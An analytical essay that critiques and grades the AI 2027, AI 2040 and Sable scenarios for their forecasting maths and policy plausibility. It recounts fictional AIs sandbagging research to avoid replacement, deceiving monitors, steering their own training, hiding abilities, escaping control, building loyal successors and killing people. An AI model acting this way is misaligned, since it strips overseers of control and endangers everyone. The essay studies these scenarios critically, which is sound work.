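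China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind OpenBrain. Its spies can probably steal a model only once, so its leaders have to choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for a better model. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy 4 per cent of the file from each of 25 servers in under two hours. The United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. After that, anyone who proposes that OpenBrain slow down has to explain why China wouldn't overtake it.

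Meanwhile the models become harder to supervise. Agent-3 now reasons in long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. Agent-4's training rewards success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain can check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and with practically no concern for people. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor it and gets worrying results. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been trying to do them badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tests are known for false alarms.

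In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The story splits into its two endings at the committee's vote on Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. American and Chinese AI systems then persuade both militaries to build robot armies. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty, in fact a bargain between themselves, under which both countries adopt a joint successor, Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons.

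In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions the copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English. To stay ahead of China, the President has OpenBrain take over most of the computing power of five American rivals, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028 and a superintelligence by April. China's AI is misaligned and betrays its makers in a secret deal with the American one. By 2030 a world government has formed under American control. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Oversight Committee, by now ten to twenty executives and officials, ever gives up its power.

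### Why Agent-4 would build a successor

To avoid being replaced, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that would lead to a successor. Yet in the race ending it designs a far more capable system that might have no use for it. Agent-4 would have to make that system share its goals, and OpenBrain's researchers have just failed to do the same with Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 a reason to try to make Agent-5 loyal to it. If Agent-4 stopped being useful, OpenBrain would notice and retrain it, so refusing to work isn't safe either. They also give Agent-4 advantages over the human researchers. Its 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, so each copy does about five years of work a month. It can build copies of itself into Agent-5's design. And it can do most of this research openly, because making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 takes much the same work as making it loyal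 to OpenBrain. Individual copies don't care about being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself, and Agent-5's one goal is to make the world safe for that collective.

Agent-4's motive is therefore consistent, but its success is less well supported. Agent-4 has conflicting drives and hasn't worked out which are its real goals. Agent-5 has to decide what "safe for Agent-4" means, and if it decides wrongly, Agent-4 can't correct the mistake any more than people could. A cautious Agent-4 might try to escape from the data centre instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the difficulty of aligning a successor as one reason an AI might do this, but they think escape is less likely because people would eventually notice.

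### Aligning AI in three months

The slowdown ending depends on equally fast alignment work by people. The committee votes in October, and OpenBrain has its first aligned model, Safer-2, in January. Researchers train Safer-1 in different ways, read its reasoning to see which goals it learned, and adjust the training. AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times as fast, so the three months would equal about five years of research at the normal pace.

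That calculation assumes that alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research. AI 2027 itself gives a reason to doubt this. Its Agent-3 is worse at alignment than at improving capabilities, partly because alignment skills are harder to train. Safer-1 also remains misaligned, and people have to read its reports and argue about them, which they can't do 20 times as fast. By April, when Safer-4 arrives, AI systems have written most of the evidence that it is safe.

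Max Harms, an alignment researcher, thinks this ending relies on unlikely good fortune. AI 2027 largely concedes this, acknowledging "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and describing the ending as a best guess at how people could muddle through, partly through luck. OpenBrain has to catch Agent-4, though AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would. The rival companies' leaders have to accept the takeover without going to court, and everyone on the committee has to refrain from seizing power while the outcome is still open. An unlikely story can still be plausible, and any detailed scenario involves an improbable chain of events. But AI 2027 gives no evidence that three months would be enough, and the whole ending depends on it.

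*AI 2027* also leaves unclear why Agent-4 does nothing decisive before OpenBrain cuts off its shared memory. Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work and handles its cybersecurity, and the scenario says it could probably break into some of the servers on which it runs. After the leak, the whole world knows that its makers suspect it, so it has good reason to prepare in the weeks when the collective is still intact. Its failure to resist after the cut is easier to explain, since the separate copies can't coordinate easily and don't mind being shut down. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a January 2026 variant of the story, changes this step and no longer assumes that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down.

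### Checking the dates

The date of March 2027 for a superhuman coder comes from a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI. METR takes tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate and records how long they take people. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months from 2024 on. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a little over a year at an 80 per cent success rate. In the story, the horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months. Each further doubling is 15 per cent easier than the last. If "easier" means that it takes 15 per cent less time, n doublings take

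T(n) = 4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15 months.

Growth from 30 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings, and T(12) is about 23 months. Starting in April 2025, the growth would end in March 2027, the date in the story. If every doubling took four months, it would take 48 months and end in April 2029. At seven months each, it would end in 2032. The assumption that doublings keep getting shorter makes the date at least two years earlier.

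Oddly, T(n) in this formula never exceeds 26.7 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite in the summer of 2027. The starting point has little effect on the forecast. If AI in April 2025 could manage only 30-second tasks, the superhuman coder would be delayed by just over two months.

The authors also ran a simulation with many possible values. It gave 2027 as the most likely single year for a superhuman coder to arrive but 2028 as the median, the date with even odds of arrival before or after. The two differ because a superhuman coder could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. The authors' personal medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. The supplement therefore supports 2027 as the most likely year, but not as the year by which the authors expected a superhuman coder. In November 2025, they added a note to the website to prevent readers from confusing the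 two.

For the next step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the authors estimate that people alone would need about 42 months. They assume that AI makes the work 5 times as fast at the start of this stretch and 25 times as fast at the end, with exponential growth in between. With x as the fraction of the work already done, the time needed is

42 × ∫₀¹ dx / (5 × 5ˣ) = 42 × 0.8 / (5 × ln 5) ≈ 4.2 months.

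The story allows five months, which matches the calculation. But the result is only as reliable as the 42 months and the two speeds, all of which are judgements. The authors think the development from capable research assistant to superintelligence, which takes a year in the story, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who uses the name titotal published the most detailed attack on the first calculation. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that *AI 2027*'s simulation was only about 300 lines of code and goes through its assumptions one by one. Much of the criticism concerns the accelerating curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes its writer's earlier trial of the simulation, with the probability of such a curve set to roughly zero. In titotal's view, a model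 needs a strong theoretical justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, checked titotal's article for errors before publication and had already released an improved model. titotal thought the new model answered some of the objections but most still stood. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" available, and that publishing it let others see and criticise the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that challenging the gaps was useful, but that titotal sometimes asked for too close a match with past data.

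An open model with a doubtful curve is easier to correct than an unexplained guess, but the doubtful curve produces the early date. The authors later moved closer to titotal's position. They published a new model around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon would mean coding was fully automated, or whether any finite one would, and people strongly disagreed about whether growth would accelerate. They now preferred to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and to estimate how often that gain in speed doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. One doubling would make them twice as fast as they are without AI, and the next would make them three times as fast.

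### What stays fixed until the vote

The first of Sarma and colleagues' three disputes is whether today's kind of model can reach human level. In *AI 2027* it can, with help from two new techniques in early 2027: the unreadable form of reasoning, and a way for a model to learn from its own slow, compute-intensive work. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help develop these techniques. Doubters say current models could not invent their own successors, but *AI 2027* simply assumes that they can.

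AI 2027 also fixes how fast AI spreads. Adoption is slow at first, partly because military purchasing rules delay it, and by October 2027 unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. After superintelligence arrives, AI spreads extremely fast in both endings, as it directs the conversion of factories to make robots.

The branch affects only the dispute about takeoff, and only slightly. Until the vote, AI research accelerates inside one company, mostly out of public view. The slowdown then delays superintelligence from December 2027 to April 2028. Neither ending has a takeoff that lasts ten years or stalls for lack of chips.

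The vote decides whether people act on ambiguous evidence that their AI is misaligned. If two committee members changed their minds, the result would flip, and so would the fate of humanity. Here "AI 2027" does what Kahn and Wiener asked of a scenario by showing what each side could do and why it hesitates. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, the executives offer extra training and monitoring, and most people in the room think a treaty or an attack on Chinese data centres is too extreme.

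Both endings also assume that alignment becomes solvable within months once enough AI labour works on it. Agent-4 solves it for its own purposes in one ending, and people solve it in the other. If alignment took decades, Agent-4 would fail too, and Agent-5 might turn on both people and Agent-4. Neither ending explores that possibility.

AI 2027 acknowledges many other uncertainties in footnotes and side notes. For example, it says in one sentence that the story would be importantly different and more optimistic if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in readable English, but it doesn't depict that future. The January 2026 variant shows how much a different assumption can change the story. It gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because by then several American companies were competing for the lead and none dominated.

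### Two kinds of reader

The authors hoped for a broad public conversation, and their work has reached policymakers. Kokotajlo testified to a United States Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. A policymaker who expects gradual change probably assumes that new abilities will appear in public products first and that governments will have years to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have debated the *AI 2027* authors, defend this kind of gradual view.

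The scenario gives this policymaker good reasons to reconsider. If a company uses its best model mainly for research, it has little reason to release it, so outsiders judge progress by older models. Evidence of misalignment may also be just a few odd test results, found when there seems to be the most to lose by stopping. Someone who thinks 2027 is far too early can still accept both points and ask, for instance, whether the government has any right to inspect unreleased models.

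A reader who already fears an AI takeover has less reason to change their views after reading the race ending. If training gives AI goals of its own, its overseers can't reliably detect them, and rivalry keeps anyone from stopping, then people lose control even without the specific events in the scenario. For this reader, the ending mostly repeats what they already believe, though it may be new to them that Agent-5 gains power by being helpful, without ever having to break out, and that a peace treaty becomes the means of takeover.

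In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain solves alignment, but the world still depends on the goodwill of ten to twenty people. This gives readers who considered alignment the whole problem a reason to think about who would control an aligned AI. The authors don't recommend this route, and they later described a planned slowdown in *AI 2040*.

### The record up to December 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65 per cent figure is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. By July, preliminary analysis of new data had raised the 65 per cent figure to about 75 per cent. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified,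 a test in which AI fixes problems in real software. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, but progress was slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo have an interest in the result because they were grading their own predictions, but they also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the development it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and revised the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

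Their forecasts soon moved back towards the original date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Both forecasts were for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, a judgement he made because one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, had so impressed him.

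The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had still given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines such a researcher as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it had to use the AI without humans or the humans without AI.

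They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR had spent 11 weeks on the study, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR combined several tests into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

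METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the story.

凤凰网 reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and 1.1 would be hardly any acceleration. METR called the 80 per cent a guess. It concluded that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. The study covered one company and mostly used tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. It also measured a rise in test scores, whereas *AI 2027* uses algorithmic progress, so comparing the two requires assumptions about how to convert one into the other.

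AI progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another. The authors graded how far AI had come by the end of 2025, while METR estimated how fast it was advancing in October 2026.

Neither result settles whether *AI 2027* is a good scenario. *AI 2027* bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and its authors consider this part much better grounded than the rest. The accuracy of these forecasts is evidence for those trends, but it reveals little about whether Agent-4 would deceive its makers or a committee would vote to stop. Even a correct ending could follow from the wrong causes, as in Polyscene's Suez scenario. If superhuman researchers arrived only in 2032, the dates would be wrong, but the account of Agent-4's motives would be no stronger or weaker.

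### The grades

*AI 2027* is not a set of scenarios, so it gets no grade for differentiation.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | The authors give reasons and evidence for the path to automated research, but not for alignment within months, which both endings need. |
| Internal consistency | Partly met | Motives and events fit together in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has warning and access but does nothing decisive before OpenBrain cuts off its shared memory. |
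| Visible driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors name many open questions, but the story branches on only one, in October 2027. |
| Challenge | Partly met | A policymaker who expects gradual change gets good reasons to reconsider. A reader who already fears a takeover mostly gets new details. |
| Traceability | Met | The authors explain how they wrote the story and why they chose both endings, and they published enough of their calculations for titotal to take them apart. They don't list the other branches they explored. |

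## AI 2040 and its planned slowdown

The AI Futures Project recommended neither of the endings in *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published the course it does recommend, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. *AI 2040* describes year by year how the United States and China could slow AI development together. According to its launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this story and would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

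*AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. According to Timewell (2026), a company blog, they think an unrestrained race is most likely, at 25 to 50 per cent.

### The deal

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China sign a deal. It allows companies to improve their AI systems quickly until the systems match top human experts, and then progress pauses while the world adjusts. Companies must publish their research, including how they design and train models, but not the weights of the most advanced ones. Dozens of companies in several countries use this research to catch up with the leaders.

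To enforce the deal, inspectors keep track of nearly all of the world's AI computing power. China and the United States also each put data centres where the other can destroy them, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. World output still grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, and Americans receive a rising citizen's dividend. In 2040, people hand control to AI systems they have learned to trust.

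*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other courses the United States could take, which the commentator Zvi lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time |
| C | Spends its lead on safety work, roughly as in *AI 2027* |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
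| S | Shuts down the development of superintelligence |

### How to test a recommendation

A normative scenario shows how to reach a chosen goal, so it doesn't fail merely because its events are unlikely. AI 2040 acknowledges that Washington will probably refuse Plan A, and this doesn't refute the scenario. But it has to show that each step can follow from the last and that the actors have reasons to take it, and explain what happens if they don't.

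The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan but predicts what would happen afterwards. The story up to the signing in 2029 therefore needs convincing motives, and the account of the eleven years after it needs the evidence readers would expect of a forecast.

AI 2040 uses "scenario scrutiny", a method its authors had described in October 2025. Someone who proposes a policy writes a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If the policy succeeds only through luck, or only if a government acts against its own interests, the writer has found a weakness. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that rival proposals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions because nobody has written them out in as much detail.

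When readers discussed the method, the AI Futures Project gave the example of a plan that works only if the American president behaves irrationally. This counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out, because its author may have a good argument that the president will behave that way.

The data centres in Canada show how telling a plan as a story can prompt objections that a general plan would not. A general plan can state that each side will be able to destroy the other's computing power, but a storyteller has to decide where the buildings stand. Kyle Corbitt, a reader quoted by Zvi, could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country because they would be a soft target for the United States.

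However, a scenario's author also decides what happens in it. Friedman objects that the authors can't stress-test a policy if they assume the political change it depends on.

### Reasons to sign

Both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead. Friedman considers this the central problem. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

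Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, equal standing under a deal at 60, and either defeat or a catastrophe at 0. If w is its chance of winning when no catastrophe happens, and d is the chance of a catastrophe, the race is worth

100 × w × (1 − d).

A leader with w = 0.8 values the race at 72 if d is 10 per cent, so it refuses the deal. If d is 50 per cent, it values the race at only 40 and signs. Its decision changes at d = 25 per cent. A government that is behind, with w = 0.2, values the race at 20 at most, so it signs no matter how likely it thinks catastrophe is. The plan therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is.

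The government that is behind can also refuse if it places little value on the deal. The plan's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party hasn't yet grasped the importance of superintelligence and will change its position once it does. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that exposes their research to foreigners. In the example, they would choose a race worth 18 to them over a deal worth 15.

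Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, concedes much of the point about Washington. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that America has extra foresight and makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they would benefit. This counts against the plan by the authors' own test, because America is also the country that gives up a lead.

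An American president who wanted the deal would still need other people's consent, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Zvi answers that political limits can shift abruptly, as they did in 2020, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions in cash. The pandemic shows that governments can act quickly at home in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that two rivals would open their most valuable research to each other.

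Tóth Csaba, a reader who commented on the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, noticed that the story leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. The omission matters because a president frightened enough of superintelligence to sign an agreement with China would also have a strong motive to take it out of private hands. A state-run project would fit badly with dozens of competing companies.

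Events in 2026 offer mixed evidence. In September, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and President Trump responded that whoever wins AI wins. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. In Plan A, the deal comes after the next presidential election, so Trump's refusal doesn't rule it out. But neither the companies' appeal nor the public's worry had changed Trump's position.

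### Reasons to stay in

According to Friedman, the authors estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 per cent a year, and the deal has a 49 per cent chance of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040. The rest of the story depends on the deal surviving, so these odds are hard to reconcile with the claim that everything after adoption is a prediction.

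If the 3 to 15 per cent covers only the adoption of Plan A, the chance that governments adopt it and it stays intact until 2040 is about 1.5 to 7 per cent. The plan can still be worth recommending if every alternative is worse, but the consequences of a collapse are then an important part of the recommendation.

Fast progress under a deal with strong oversight was unstable in the invented cross-impact example. To make it last, Plan A adds the threat of destruction. A government that cheats gains g if nobody notices and loses l if its rival finds out and retaliates. With p as the chance of detection, cheating pays if

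(1 − p) × g > p × l, which is the same as p < g / (g + l).

If the loss is nine times the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 10 per cent. The loss grows as a country builds more data centres within its rival's reach, so the threat becomes stronger over time. But the gain from cheating may also grow, because a secret project has less left to do once published research is close to superintelligence.

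The calculation also assumes that the rival would carry out its threat, even though it would lose its own data centres in return. In nuclear deterrence, radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous training run gives no comparable signal, and experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous. Friedman points out that exposed data centres, unlike nuclear forces, can't survive a first strike and hit back, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to strike or seize first, perhaps during a false alarm.

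Plan A also gives no clear procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. In the story, countries bargain over which training practices are unsafe, and the more powerful ones have more influence. That may be realistic, but it means the deal's rules do little to ensure the sensible decisions that the story shows participating governments making throughout the 2030s. A Chinese or American official would want to know how a disagreement ends if neither side gives way.

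Enforcement also depends on technology that isn't ready. The plan calls for declarations and equipment changes covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power within about three years. Friedman reports that the authors' own assessment found that many essential verification systems don't exist yet, and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or is behind schedule. He would begin with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, and inspections of declared civilian data centres. These would be much easier to agree on, but they wouldn't by themselves delay superintelligence for a decade.

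### Public research and a speed limit

AI 2040 makes companies publish their research as part of the slowdown, even though publishing usually speeds a field up. It argues that secrecy drives the race. A company that has to publish each discovery gains little by rushing towards it, and outsiders can spot a dangerous training method before anyone scales it up. Publishing also keeps more companies at the frontier, which makes it harder for one of them to gain power over everyone else. Governments control the pace by controlling computing power rather than by restricting knowledge.

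This is consistent as long as hardware remains the bottleneck. Publishing research makes cheating easier to recognise, but it also helps those who hide from inspectors. Suppose that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, and that 1 per cent of the world's stock in 2029 escaped the count. In just under seven years, that hidden 1 per cent could do as much as the whole stock could in 2029. Real progress might be slower under the deal, and some methods work only at a scale that is hard to hide. AI 2040 devotes a supplement to covert projects, but published research would still make those projects more productive.

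The long pause at the level of top human experts causes a related difficulty. Millions of systems at that level would be at work in the 2030s, and top human experts can do AI research, but in the scenario publicly released systems have to be bad at it. Developers would have to keep this valuable skill out of otherwise very capable systems for years, while competitors everywhere had a reason to restore it.

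Tom Davidson raised the problem of "dry tinder". If chips pile up during the slowdown and the deal then breaks, companies could use all of them at once and move faster than if nobody had slowed down. Zvi notes that AI 2040 partly addresses this with mutual destruction, since the new computing power would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. This works only if the destruction is prompt and nearly complete. If the deal decays gradually, with each side ignoring more and more of the rules, it might never trigger the destruction.

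### Disputes about the premise

Many critics reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that superintelligence arrives by 2040 on every path in the scenario unless people make an enormous effort to stop it. He would side with the critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology and would be closer to the authors if he were sure that superintelligence was due in 2030, but he is sure of neither.

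Buterin suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Each camp could accept this because each expects to be right. Zvi, who expects superintelligence soon, likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because people have rushed past earlier red lines. The suggestion gives people who don't yet share the scenario's premise a course of action, which the scenario itself doesn't offer.

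Ramez Naam, another critic, thinks the controls on computing power are likely to lead to authoritarianism, though he accepts that the authors intend the opposite. Zvi replies that Naam compares the plan with a world where companies develop AI at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. That reply is fair, but the risk of authoritarianism remains. The threat of destruction deters a secret race, but neither government has a comparable reason to stop the other from reading its own citizens' conversations with AI, so the privacy rules would be the easiest part of the deal to drop.

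Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the plan is too weak. He expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead, though he thinks attempting Plan A might persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, a shutdown. AI 2040 expresses sympathy for a shutdown but considers it unstable and hard to get support for. It doesn't rate Plan A as very stable either, so the comparison depends on how much safety research each deal would allow before it broke down.

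Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, called it an optimistic forecast. Readers can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Ngo wanted a slower handover to AI and suggested removing the dates. According to Zvi, Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts. Zvi defends the dates, saying critics would have complained at once without them. Dates also make the plan easier to check, but the year 2040 isn't special, since the authors don't know how long alignment will take.

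The news coverage illustrates Ngo's worry. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the recommendation as "slow everything down". Larsen had to explain to another critic, Maxwell Tabarrok, that the plan lets companies quickly scale AI to the level of top human experts before any pause.

### If one company slowed down alone

The AI Futures Project doesn't count on a company slowing down without a treaty. It expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down on its own to reduce existential risk.

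A pause by one company would gain little time if its rivals carried on. If each pause postponed dangerous capabilities by three days, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would take more than 1,200 pauses to add up to the ten years in Plan A. The company would bear the whole burden of each pause, which is an argument for coordination.

Such a pause could show that a company can stop its largest training runs and start them again without ruining itself. It wouldn't test the hard parts of a treaty, because the company wouldn't have to give away its research or prove to a rival that it had stopped, and it could resume whenever it chose. It also wouldn't show whether the American or Chinese government would accept such limits.

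### The grades

Only Plan A gets a full story, and the other four plans serve as brief comparisons, so *AI 2040* gets no grade for differentiation.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | The authors explain in detail how the deal would work, but they give Washington too little reason to sign it and rely on America making only good choices. |
| Internal consistency | Partly met | Public research fits a controlled pace only while inspectors can find nearly all computing power. The authors also predict a decade of success from a deal that they give about even odds of lasting. |
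| Visible driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors compare five American strategies and estimate the risk of collapse. They don't follow a future in which superintelligence fails to arrive or the government takes over the companies. |
| Challenge | Partly met | Policymakers who think a slowdown means stagnation, and safety advocates who favour secrecy, get good reasons to reconsider. Readers who don't expect superintelligence get few. |
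| Traceability | Met | The authors publish their assumptions, their comparison of plans and their odds of failure, and Friedman could use those odds against them. Readers need a supplement to separate hopes from predictions. |

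## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Nate Soares prefers a shutdown to Plan A, and he argues for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human being will die. Part I gives their reasons, and the final part calls for a worldwide halt. Part II, titled "One Extinction Scenario" according to SuperSummary's study guide, tells the story of an AI called Sable.

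In the near future, a company named Galvanic finishes training an AI model named Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling, quotes the book's description of the model with page numbers. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic gives it a large set of mathematics problems and runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours.

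During the run, Sable works out how to influence its own training. It knows that Galvanic will adjust it the next day based on its answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while solving a few of the problems. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but a proof would attract attention. Galvanic tested its safeguards on earlier models, and Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that they don't trigger an alarm.

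Sable escapes, tampers with a smaller model that Galvanic makes from it, and builds specialised versions of itself that follow its orders. A pandemic strikes in several waves. Sable becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control of the world, and in the end nobody survives.

### A predictable end and an unpredictable path

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow the Sable story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they compare predicting the order of technical breakthroughs to predicting the weather a month ahead. They think the ending is predictable, though, because "almost all pathways have the same endpoint". They set the story close to the present because that was easier to write. They call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since the real future will contain odd details that readers would reject in a story.

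They sketch three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more general kind of AI. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, people patch its faults, and the AI systems eventually become able to push humanity aside if they act together. The openings differ on all three disputes that Sarma and colleagues identified, about scaling, diffusion and takeoff, yet each leads to extinction.

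If that is right, a reader who sees only one path misses little. But one story can't support a claim about nearly all paths. Yudkowsky and Soares say ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, which is true only if the stories don't share the premise in dispute. Suppose P is the chance that the premises common to every story hold, r the chance that any one route to takeover then works, and n the number of independent routes. The chance of the ending is

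P × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

If there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI would try to win (P), and each route independently has a 20 per cent chance of working (r), then ten routes give a 45 per cent chance that it wins. Thirty routes give almost 50 per cent, and adding more can't raise the total above 50. Sable's many options are a good answer to someone who can't imagine how an AI could win, but they give no reason to believe that it would try.

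On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that they will make the AI too easy to align or too weak. A story that ends well would therefore have to change the assumptions that the AI is hard to align and that it is very capable, which Yudkowsky and Soares say are supported by the arguments in Part I. A reader couldn't learn this from the story alone, because Sable overcomes every obstacle and nothing indicates which of them could have saved anyone.

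In February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story with similar premises but a different ending. His AI also develops inside one company, escapes its makers' control and defeats humanity, but it keeps a small number of people alive. Extinction therefore requires both a loss of control and an AI that doesn't care even slightly whether people exist. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction, because he doesn't expect progress to be so fast or AI so hard to control.

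### The premises behind the ending

| Premise | What the book argues | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals differ from those its makers intended | Training for general ability produces goals that nobody chose | Sable's particular goals leave no room for people |
| The AI can plan against people and win | Machines can far exceed human intelligence, and that gives them power | Sable can already win before it becomes vastly superintelligent |
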